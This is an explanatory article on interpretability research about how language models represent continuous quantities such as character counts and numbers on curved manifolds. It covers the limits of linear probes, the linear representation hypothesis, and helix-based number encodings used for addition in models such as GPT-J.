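# Continuous quantities on curved feature manifolds in language models

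## Quantities, directions and curves in a language model's activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. It has to keep track of quantities such as the size of a number in a sum, the position of a word in a document, or the year of an event. Interpretability researchers try to find these quantities inside a trained model and work out what the model does with them. The easiest tool to use is a linear probe, a linear regression that predicts the quantity from the model's internal numbers. When the probe predicts well, people tend to conclude that the model represents the quantity, and often also that it does so along a straight line.

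A linear probe can accurately read a quantity from a language model's activations even when the model doesn't represent that quantity along a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model needs a count of the characters in the current line. A linear probe reads that count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but the model represents the count along a curve that twists through several dimensions.

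### Tools for reading an activation

Software splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), and a language model receives the tokens' index numbers rather than their letters. The model keeps a vector for each token, usually several thousand numbers long. Its layers process this vector in sequence, each adding its output to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, written h below.

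A linear value probe predicts a quantity y from h by

ŷ = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h and b is a constant. To fit it, a researcher runs the model on texts with known values of y, saves the activations, and chooses w and b to keep the squared errors small. The usual score, on fresh texts, is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

with ȳ the average of y. A probe that always outputs the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

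A classification probe has a separate output for each possible value. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives a form of this probe for word classes, softmax(Ah + b). Each row of the matrix A produces a score for one value, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A probe for character counts from 1 to 150 therefore has 150 rows. Training treats 41 and 42 as no more alike than 41 and 120, so the probe does not assume that the values lie in order along a line, and it can succeed on shapes where a value probe fails.

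Unlike both probes, principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. If three components hold nearly all the variance, the vectors lie close to a flat three-dimensional space and one can plot them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique's use in this field to Elman (1991), who used it to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it went through a sentence word by word.

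Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also work without labels. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) write the rebuilt activation as D·ReLU(Eh), where h is the original activation. The matrix E computes how strongly each dictionary entry fires, the ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the columns of D are the directions. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of active entries. Researchers hope that each entry will match one recognisable thing in the text.

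None of these methods shows whether the model uses what the researcher has found. Activation patching tests this. The researcher replaces all or part of an activation with one from another run and watches the output. If swapping in the part that carries a high character count makes the model break the line early, then the model was using the count from that part of the activation. A probe can test whether a feature becomes readable in the activation, but not whether later computation depends on it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that researchers often confuse these two claims.

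### Control tasks

Even the claim that a property can be read from activations needs some care, because a probe is itself a trained model and may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. For part-of-speech tagging, they built a control task with the same 45 possible outputs, in which each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned a tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

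On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, which tests how well a probe can memorise noise. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more powerful probe gained 0.1 points on tagging and more than 20 on the control task, which is a decent argument for keeping probes linear.

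*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the method gives each word one fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity of language and leaves a rather trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy measures the probe alone. In its experiments, control accuracy was substantially lower on a model with random weights, so the activations also contribute to control accuracy.

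For quantities I'd expect that last point to be a strength, if anything.

One control is to assign a random number to each character count and train a value probe on those numbers. The probe can fit them as easily as the true counts if the activations for the 150 counts all point in unrelated directions. If the activations lie on a straight line, the probe can fit only the true counts, up to scale and offset. A curve through a handful of dimensions falls between these cases, so how well the probe fits random numbers gives information about the shape of the activations.

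### Three meanings of "linear"

When someone writes that a model represents a quantity linearly, they may mean any of these:

- Readable: some linear map takes the activation to the value.
- Flat: as the value changes, the activations stay inside a subspace of few dimensions.
- Straight: the activation moves along one direction as the value grows, h = h₀ + y·v for a fixed vector v.

A straight representation is also readable and flat. The reverse fails, and a helix is the easiest way to see it. Take three of the model's several thousand dimensions and let the number y sit at

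h(y) = (cos(2πy/10), sin(2πy/10), y/10)

which is a spiral staircase that makes one turn every ten numbers. It is flat in the sense above, since three dimensions hold all of it. It is readable without error: multiply the third coordinate by 10. But it is not straight. Going from 0 to 5 moves the activation by (−2, 0, 0.5), and going from 5 to 10 moves it by (2, 0, 0.5). Those are equal steps in the number and almost opposite steps in the activation.

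The difference matters when one tries to change the number instead of reading it. Adding 0.5 to the third coordinate of the point for 0 makes the probe read 5. But the new point is a distance of 2 from the real position of 5, which is on the other side of the staircase, and only 0.5 from the positions of 0 and 10. It is unknown whether a model would treat the altered activation as a 5. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes a related point in general terms. The weights of a probe and a vector added to an activation are lists of the same length, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. Identifying one with the other requires choosing a way to measure lengths and angles.

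A value probe can fail even when the curve lies in a plane. On a circle, such as the one Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week, any linear reading rises along one half and falls along the other, so no value probe can follow the position all the way round.

A linear probe can recover a quantity accurately even when the activations representing it lie on a curved surface. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation in which points from a square pass through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. They compared an untrained network with one trained to predict the two coordinates under a penalty on large weights. With 1,024 output features, linear probes recovered the coordinates about equally well from both networks, although the representations had different shapes. The trained network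 represented the square as a flat plane, with 99.57% of the variance in two principal components. The untrained network bent it into a saddle, with about a quarter of the variance in the top two components.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the confusion comes from how the field phrased its central assumption. In early word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic generalised this into what people now call the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that features, meaning the properties of the input that a network picks up, correspond to directions in activation space. An activation is then a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of a feature and each x its strength. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) still describes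 an activation as a sum of "feature vectors". Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

Some people state the hypothesis more strongly than others. Lewis Smith's 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues point out, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of the features the hypothesis covers.

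Park and colleagues, also in 2024, split the hypothesis differently, into three claims: the examples of a concept share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They showed that the three agree under a suitable choice of inner product. Their result covers only a model's last layer and concepts that come in opposing pairs, such as male and female. The question of whether a representation curves hardly arises for these concepts, because there is only one step between two values, but it does arise for a quantity, which has many ordered values.

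Engels and colleagues divided the hypothesis in a way that suits quantities better. They describe it as claiming both that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sparse sum of such features. They disputed the first claim and kept a version of the second in which features may have several dimensions. Their title uses the description "not linear", and a discussion followed about whether it fits a circle. They have since clarified that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

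### Features with more than one dimension

That discussion prompted Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 definition, to revise it in a note that Adam Jermyn edited for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah concedes that the old wording conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he thinks the second matters much more. In his revision, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if scaling a feature up makes it stronger. Neither condition requires a feature to be a single direction.

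A multidimensional feature, or feature manifold, can meet both conditions, but they constrain its geometry. The manifold can combine with other features by addition if it is at right angles to them, or nearly so. The scaling condition turns each point of the manifold into a ray from the origin, up to a constant offset. Moving out along a ray makes the feature stronger, while moving to another ray changes its meaning. For a character count, the rays for 41 and 42 would lie close together. Each value still has its own direction, which is why a classification probe, with a separate row for each value, can work on a curve.

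Olah prefers to describe the representation as a single manifold on grounds of continuity, though one could also describe it as a group of ordinary features that happen to fire together. He writes that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence for a continuous representation. He offers this as a consideration, not a strict test, and isn't confident that any of these definitions will last.

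Engels and colleagues use a more formal criterion, under which a feature is irreducibly multidimensional if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. If latitude and longitude are independent, for example, a map position is just two separate features. A circle doesn't split this way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

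Such an object has both an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers you need to locate a point on the object. For a wire it is one, the distance from one end, however much you bend the wire. The embedding dimension, which Gurnee and colleagues call extrinsic, is how many dimensions of space the object takes up. A straight wire takes up one, a wire bent into a flat hoop takes up two, and a wire coiled into a spring takes up three. For the character count, the intrinsic dimension is one and the embedding dimension is several. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension is too few to keep the different counts apart, and that one dimension per count would be wasteful.

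A linear value probe is like holding a straight ruler up in this room and reading the ant's position along it. If the wire is an upright spring, the ant's height gives its distance along the wire very well. If the wire is a hoop, no placement of the ruler gives that distance. PCA shows which dimensions of the room the wire mostly occupies, but Olah warns against dismissing the rest as noise, since the small components may be needed to tell nearby points apart.

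A low probe score can also come from training the probe on the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues describe an example from a small GPT that Nanda and colleagues studied, which was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black stones against white ones were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble early in their line-breaking work, when they were training probes for quantities other than the ones the model represents cleanly. New labels were enough in the Othello case because the feature was linear. If a quantity is represented on a curve, a linear probe can score badly even with the right labels. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the quantity is absent or present in a shape that a linear probe can't detect.

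## How much of a curve a linear probe can read

For a simple curve, we can calculate the best score any linear value probe could reach, even with unlimited data. The numbers below without a citation come from such calculations on idealised curves, not from measurements of a model.

### A circle

Suppose a quantity y is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the activation goes around a circle k whole times as y increases from 0 to 1, so that its position is (cos 2πky, sin 2πky). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the best value probe's R² is the sum of their squared correlations with y.

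The cosine contributes nothing, because it is symmetric about the middle of the range and y rises steadily through it. For the sine, integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ y sin(2πky) dy = −1/(2πk)

The sine averages to zero, so this integral is its covariance with y. The sine has variance 1/2 and y has variance 1/12, which gives

R² = (1/(2πk))² / (1/2 × 1/12) = 6/(π²k²)

That is 0.61 for one turn, 0.15 for two and 0.006 for ten.

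On a single turn covering 0 to 100, the best linear probe computes 50 − 31.8 sin(2πy/100), where y is the true value. It returns 18 for 25 and 82 for 75, which is fairly close, but it returns 50 for both 0 and 50, and 52 for 99. Its typical error is 18, even though the activation determines the value exactly, since y is the angle divided by 2π, times 100. With ten turns, the angle still gives the position within a turn but not which turn it is. A researcher who saw only the ten-turn score of 0.006 would probably conclude that the model doesn't represent the number.

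In an appendix, Kutluozen and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the hue of a cartoon face from an image model's features. The predictions bend away from the true values at both ends of the scale, where hue wraps round, but their correlation with the true values was still 0.93. If the features formed a single circle with evenly spread hues, a linear probe could reach at most 0.78 (the square root of 0.61), so they must contain more than a single circle.

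### A helix

Adding a third coordinate, c·y, turns the circle into a helix, which a value probe can read along its axis. If that coordinate carries noise of standard deviation σ, reading it alone gives

R² = c²V / (c²V + σ²)

where V is the variance of y. The spiral staircase from earlier, with radius 1 and a height of y/10, is a convenient case. Over the integers 0 to 99, noise of 0.2 on every coordinate leaves R² at 0.995 and a typical error of 2.

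The circular part of the same noisy activation determines the last digit to within about 0.3. The probe gets almost nothing from it, because the coordinates of a circle that turns ten times barely correlate with y. So a value probe on a helix can score 0.995 and still miss the most precise information in the activation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a similar structure in the language model GPT-J, with a roughly straight coordinate alongside several circles for the numbers 0 to 99.

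### High scores and exact numbers

A linear probe can have a high R² and still get most integers wrong, because R² measures the probe's error relative to the spread of the values. The integers 0 to 99 have a variance of 833. An R² of 0.997 leaves 0.3% of that variance unexplained, or 2.5, so the typical error is √2.5, about 1.6. Rounding gives the right integer only when the error is below 0.5, which happens about a quarter of the time if the errors follow a bell curve.

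| Values | R² | Typical error | Right after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 0.997 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 0 to 99 | 0.99992 | 0.26 | 95% |
| 0 to 999 | 0.997 | 16 | 2.5% |
| 0 to 999 | 1 − 8×10⁻⁷ | 0.26 | 95% |

A wider range of values makes a given R² easier to reach but the exact value harder to read. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about 5 characters if the counts from 1 to 150 were evenly spread. Rounding the probe's output would then give the right count about one time in thirteen.

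*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from Zhu and colleagues' earlier linear probes, whose outputs correlated highly with the true number but seldom matched it. Levy and Geva take this as a sign that a linear representation alone can't explain how models do exact arithmetic. The probes' score alone doesn't settle that, because a noisy straight line and a clean helix with a noisy axis can produce the same R².

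### Why a model might bend the line

Suppose a model has to keep its activations for a number within a distance A of some centre, and everything else in the activation adds noise of 0.2A to each coordinate. How precisely can the model store the numbers 0 to 99?

- On a straight line from −A to A, neighbouring numbers are 0.02A apart, so the noise amounts to an error of about 9.9.
- On a circle of radius A with period 100, neighbours are 0.063A apart and the error falls to about 3.2. The circle is π times as long as the line and fits in the same space.
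- On a circle with period 10, neighbours are 0.63A apart and the error is about 0.32, but 7, 17 and 27 all land on the same point.

The two circles together recover the whole number. Suppose the slow circle gives 49.6 and the fast one gives 7.2. The candidates are then 37.2, 47.2, 57.2 and so on. The closest to 49.6 is 47.2, which rounds to 47. Under the noise assumed here, this method gives the exact number about 78% of the time, compared with 12% for the slow circle alone and 4% for the line. The comparison slightly favors the pair, because two circles of radius A put the activation at a distance of 1.4A. If both circles shrink so that the total distance is A again, the pair is right 54% of the time, still far above the line's 4%.

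Decimal digits work in much the same way. Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each digit on its own circle. They gave the models numbers up to 2,000 and fitted one pair of coordinates per digit on 1,800 of them. On the other 200, the fit recovered all of a number's digits 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. For most other number bases, accuracy stayed below 20%. The tens digit stays at 4 from 40 to 49 and then jumps, so a digit circle differs slightly from the slow circle in the calculation.

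Reading the whole value from a single circle gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. The circle could be missing or just noisy, because with 2,000 values on one circle, noise of an eighth of the radius is enough to reduce exact readings to 1%.

Levy and Geva suggest that models represent numbers by their digits because this makes them less sensitive to noise. On a number line, a 1% error turns 120 into 121, but the same error in a single digit is too small to change it. They didn't test this directly, but Llama's mistakes fit a code built from separate parts. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit. A noisy number line would mostly give answers that are slightly off. In the two-circle calculation above, nearly half of the mistakes are off by exactly ten.

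Bending also has a drawback, because it brings distant points closer together. Two points a distance r apart along a circle of radius A are only 2A sin(r/2A) apart in a straight line, and never more than 2A. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculate how this affects a linear probe that separates two groups of activations, such as those for texts with male and female markers. They score the probe by the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. As the groups move apart along a circle or sphere, the score levels off at Φ(√2·A/σ), where σ is the scatter within each group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit is practically 1 when σ = 0.2A, and falls to 0.92 only when σ reaches A. Curvature therefore does little harm to a probe that separates two distant values, but far more to one that has to put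 a hundred values in order.

### Curves that a linear probe reads anyway

The formula for the circle also shows how a very bent curve can become readable. Take the circle that makes one turn, and add a second pair of coordinates that goes round twice over the same range, a third that goes round three times, and so on. These coordinates are all uncorrelated, so their contributions add:

R² = (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²)

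The probe reaches an R² of 0.76 with two pairs, 0.83 with three and 0.94 with ten. The infinite sum is π²/6, so R² approaches 1 as more pairs are added. The curve gets no straighter, but it bends through 2m dimensions, and the probe combines sine waves from those dimensions to approximate a straight line.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind, with the same constant 6/π², for word embeddings (vectors learned from which words occur near each other). Their theory assumes that how often two dates occur together depends only on the time between them. Under this assumption, the embeddings consist of sine and cosine coordinates, and the slowest waves are the largest. They tested this on years, using embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and a linear probe's error fell at about the predicted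 rate as they included more coordinates. Once there were as many coordinates as training years, the probe fitted those years almost perfectly, but its error on years outside the training set rose sharply.

Noise limits how accurately a linear probe can read a quantity from the curve. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the wave with j turns has an amplitude roughly proportional to 1/j, so the probe has to scale up the faster waves, which also amplifies their noise. If the noise in every coordinate is a fifth of the largest amplitude, the best linear probe can't exceed an R² of about 0.75, however many waves the curve contains.

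So a successful linear probe doesn't show that the encoding is straight, and Kutluozen and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem in practice. In the simulation described earlier, an untrained network needed only about 100 output features for a linear probe to recover the coordinates almost perfectly. They also prove that, with enough random features, some linear map can recover almost any smooth quantity. A good score may therefore reflect the number of features and be only weak evidence of what the network learned.

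Their main remedy is to predict the activation from the quantities, rather than the quantities from the activation. They measure the share of the activation's variance that the quantities explain, and call this reverse predictivity. In the simulation with 1,024 features, where forward scores didn't distinguish the networks, the reverse R² was 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty and about 0.2 for the untrained one.

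Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the test to DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained image model, on cartoon scenes with 12 known positions of people and animals. The forward R² was 0.88, but the reverse R² was only 0.18. A copy with random weights had a reverse R² of 0.02. Curvature may not account for all of the shortfall, because the scenes contain more than positions and an image model probably also represents the rest. To allow for this, they calculated the most that any 12 quantities could explain. In one of their two drawing styles, that maximum was 0.61 and the positions reached 0.21, about a third of it.

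Two further checks test whether the quantities align with the largest principal components and whether a probe fitted on one drawing style works on the other. In the second check, the average correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, using features averaged over the image. For the random network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

The reverse test gives a low score to a quantity encoded faithfully along a curve, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. On a perfect, noiseless circle, a linear function of y explains 61% of the sine coordinate and none of the cosine, so the reverse R² is only 0.30. If the researcher enters the quantity as a cosine and sine pair instead, the score is 1. On one of Kutluozen and colleagues' benchmarks, changing how they encoded the quantities reversed whether the trained or untrained network scored higher. A low reverse score rules out a flat encoding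 that dominates the activation, but not an orderly curved one. All of the paper's experiments used image models, so we don't yet know what results the tests would give on a language model.

### What the bend does to local errors

*Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation* (Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues, 2026) examines the same geometry within small neighbourhoods. It uses 86,471 galaxy images, five image encoders and labels such as brightness and redshift, so it isn't about language models either. A probe's output is linear in the activation but bends along a curved surface, as the sine-shaped output on the circle did. That bend helps if the true label bends the same way over the surface, and adds error if it doesn't. In the paper's expansion, the error from mismatched bends grows with the fourth power of the neighbourhood's size, so it matters little among very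 close neighbours.

To test this, they took 512 galaxies, each with its 2,048 nearest neighbours, and removed the part of the probe's output that came from the surface's bend. Keeping the bend gave a better fit at 79 to 99% of the galaxies, depending on the encoder and label. A bend of the same size, rotated to point in the wrong directions, helped at only 17 to 34%. So curvature mostly helped the probe on this data.

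In the galaxy data, correcting the bend separately in each neighbourhood raised R² on held-out neighbours by 0.006 to 0.010, and less than half of that gain came from curvature. Accuracy was also lower where the two bends disagreed, but label noise explained most of that association. The same correction removed 18 to 22% of the local error for three of four chemical properties in a set of 130,744 molecules, so the galaxy figures aren't a general limit. They do suggest that researchers should check the labels before blaming curvature for a probe's errors.

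### Reading the nearest point on a curve

A readout that takes the curve into account needs only one change to the linear probe. It still begins with a linear map, but the map has several outputs, one for each coordinate of the curve:

z = Wh + b
ŷ = the value y whose point γ(y) lies nearest to z

Here γ(y) is the point on the curve for the value y. If γ is a straight line, this is an ordinary value probe. If γ is a circle, finding the nearest point means taking the angle of z, as Levy and Geva did for each digit. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also turns an angle into a digit, and reports that linear probes did poorly on the same three-digit sums. The sinusoidal probe, described later, uses several circles at once.

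The researcher can choose the curve in advance and fit W so that each activation lands near its target, or trace the curve from the data. Gurnee and colleagues describe the second approach for the character count. They project the activation into the subspace that holds the curve, take the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate, and treat the length of the projection as the model's confidence. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) instead covers a curve of number estimates with a family of linear probes, each of which works only near its own value. It also finds that interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 gives one for 350.

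This readout is closer to a classification probe than it may look. Expanding the squared distance between z and γ(y) shows that the nearest point is the one with the highest score

γ(y)·z − ½|γ(y)|²

which is linear in the activation for each y. It is therefore a classification probe whose rows have to lie on a curve. For 1,000 values and activations of 4,096 entries, a free classification probe has about 4.1 million weights, while a map into eight coordinates has about 33,000. Because the curve is fixed between the training values, the smaller probe can also output a value it never saw in training.

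The extra coordinates help only if the model's representation contains a circle for W to find. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) fitted the same kind of circular probe for the last digit to the number embeddings of two small models. On new numbers, the probe was right 84% of the time for the model trained on nine-digit addition and 11% of the time, close to chance, for the one trained on three-digit addition.

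## Whole numbers on a helix, and how models add them

Researchers first found numbers on circles in networks trained on modular addition, where the total starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, much as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on such sums. The networks that got new sums right had arranged the numbers in circles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out that such networks add by turning each number into an angle and rotating. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock algorithm and also found networks that used the same circles differently, in what they called the Pizza algorithm.

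Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periodic structure in ordinary addition too, where circles are less obviously useful because the numbers don't wrap round. They trained GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. To follow the calculation, they applied the model's last step, which turns an activation into a score for each possible answer, to earlier layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct one. The scores that individual layers contributed also rose and fell in waves along the number line, with strong periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 alongside much longer ones.

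Each transformer layer has attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that transforms each token's activation separately. When Zhou and colleagues removed the waves longer than about 10 from the outputs of both, accuracy fell to 6%. When they removed the shorter waves instead, it fell to 27%. The long waves mattered mainly in the MLPs, where removing them produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. The short waves mattered mainly in the attention heads, where removing them produced errors smaller than 6. So the model combined a rough estimate of the answer's size with precise information about remainders, like the slow and fast circles in the earlier calculation.

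The waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on addition alone showed no short waves and got only 94.44% of sums right. A smaller GPT-2 trained this way got 53.95% right, but it got 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it a pretrained model's embeddings (the vectors that tokens start with) and kept them fixed. However, *Convergent Evolution* shows that training on addition alone can also produce Fourier features, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. When each number is a single token, as it was for Zhou and colleagues, the outcome varies with the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights.

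### The generalized helix

Most of Zhou and colleagues' evidence came from a model with extra training on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three open models without such training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models treat each number and each answer as a single token, so they produce the whole answer in one step. Most of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, which has 28 layers and MLPs simpler than Llama's.

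They began with GPT-J's activations after its first layer. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rises almost in a straight line. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, shows strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal numbers, whose last digit repeats every ten and whose parity repeats every two. The evidence for the period of 2 was fragile at this stage, since it appeared when they analyzed 360 numbers but not 361.

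To describe the line and the waves together, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the generalized helix:

helix(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) lists nine functions of the number a: a itself, and a Fourier feature (a cosine and a sine) for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each column of the matrix C gives the direction and size of one function in the activation. The spiral staircase from earlier had one circle and one straight axis, while this curve has four circles sharing one straight axis. It spans eight dimensions rather than nine because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number.

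To find C at a given layer, they used PCA to reduce the activations on the token for a to 100 dimensions. They then fitted a linear regression from the nine functions to those 100 dimensions, and mapped the result back to the full activation. This resembles the reverse test of Kutluozen and colleagues, with sines and cosines among the inputs. In the fit for GPT-J, the columns of C are mostly at right angles to each other, except that the columns for the straight axis and the sine of period 100 point in similar directions. Columns for longer periods tend to be larger.

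They chose the period of 100 partly because that wave was strong and partly because they expected a model working with decimal numbers to use it. The helix describes only the numbers up to 99. When they included numbers up to 360, the first principal component jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different region of its activation space from smaller numbers.

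### Patching the helix into a sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix, since a good fit alone doesn't show that it does. For example, while the model computes 41 + 35, they replace the activation on the token 41 with the fitted helix's version of 27. They then measure how much this raises the logit of 62, which is the score the model gives that token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the helix contains the information about 27 that GPT-J needs, the logit should rise nearly as much as when they insert the real activation for 27.

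The table compares the helix with three other descriptions of the activation: the circles without the straight axis, the first nine principal components, and a degree-nine polynomial in *a*. It gives the average rise in the logit of the right answer at each method's best layer, for addition and five other tasks.

| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
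| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full activation and PCA recovers 74%, even though PCA can pick the nine directions with the most variance and the form of the helix is fixed in advance. The polynomial recovers only 37%. It can follow a straight line and one slow turn, but it changes direction at most eight times, and a wave of period 10 changes direction about twenty times between 0 and 99. Most of the gap between the polynomial and the helix therefore comes from the circles with short periods.

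Leaving out the straight axis worsens the result by only 0.38. The model may still use the number's overall size, because the circle of period 100 makes a single turn over this range and so carries much of the same information.

PCA did better than the helix on three tasks: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving for x. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations probably contain other structure needed for these tasks.

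Several controls test whether nine functions could fit anything. A helix fitted on 80% of the numbers still did better than PCA when patched in for the other 20%. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no effect on the answer. Deleting the helix's directions from the activation hurt GPT-J's addition about as much as deleting the entire activation.

The paper also tested for continuity, which Olah had suggested as evidence for a genuine manifold. It fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 falling between 89 and 95. This is evidence that the slow circle is continuous, but it doesn't test the fast circles and can't show whether GPT-J would place 92.5 on the curve.

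### The Clock algorithm

Once numbers are angles, one can add them by rotating. For a period T, the angle of a number a is 360° × a/T, and the angle of a + b is the angle of a plus the angle of b. For 27 + 35, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | it is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
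| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | it ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | it is 62, or 62 plus a multiple of 100 |

Because of noise, the circle of period 100 only places the answer near 62, and the circles with shorter periods rule out 61 and 63. There is no separate step for carrying. The circle of period 10 records 7 + 5 = 12 as 2, and the circle of period 100 includes the carried 10. All four circles give the same angles for 62 and 162, so only the straight axis distinguishes them.

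Adding the activations for 27 and 35 isn't enough to add the angles. On the circle of period 10, 27 sits at (−0.31, −0.95) and 35 at (−1, 0). The sum of these vectors points to 216°, which is the position of 6, the average of the last digits 7 and 5. To reach 72°, the position of 2, a network has to multiply coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

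Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to trace the calculation through GPT-J. The model produces the answer at the last token, the equals sign, so it must first bring both numbers there. Twenty of its attention heads account for 84% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of these, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Four heads in layers 15 to 18 carry a mixture of a, b and a + b, and may help with the addition. The remaining five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, pass the answer to the output.

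The MLPs perform most of the computation. Those in layers 14 to 18 use the helices for a and b to produce one for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits for the answer. At some layers, patching in an approximation of the last token's activation works better when the approximation is built from the nine functions applied to a + b than when it is built from 27 principal components.

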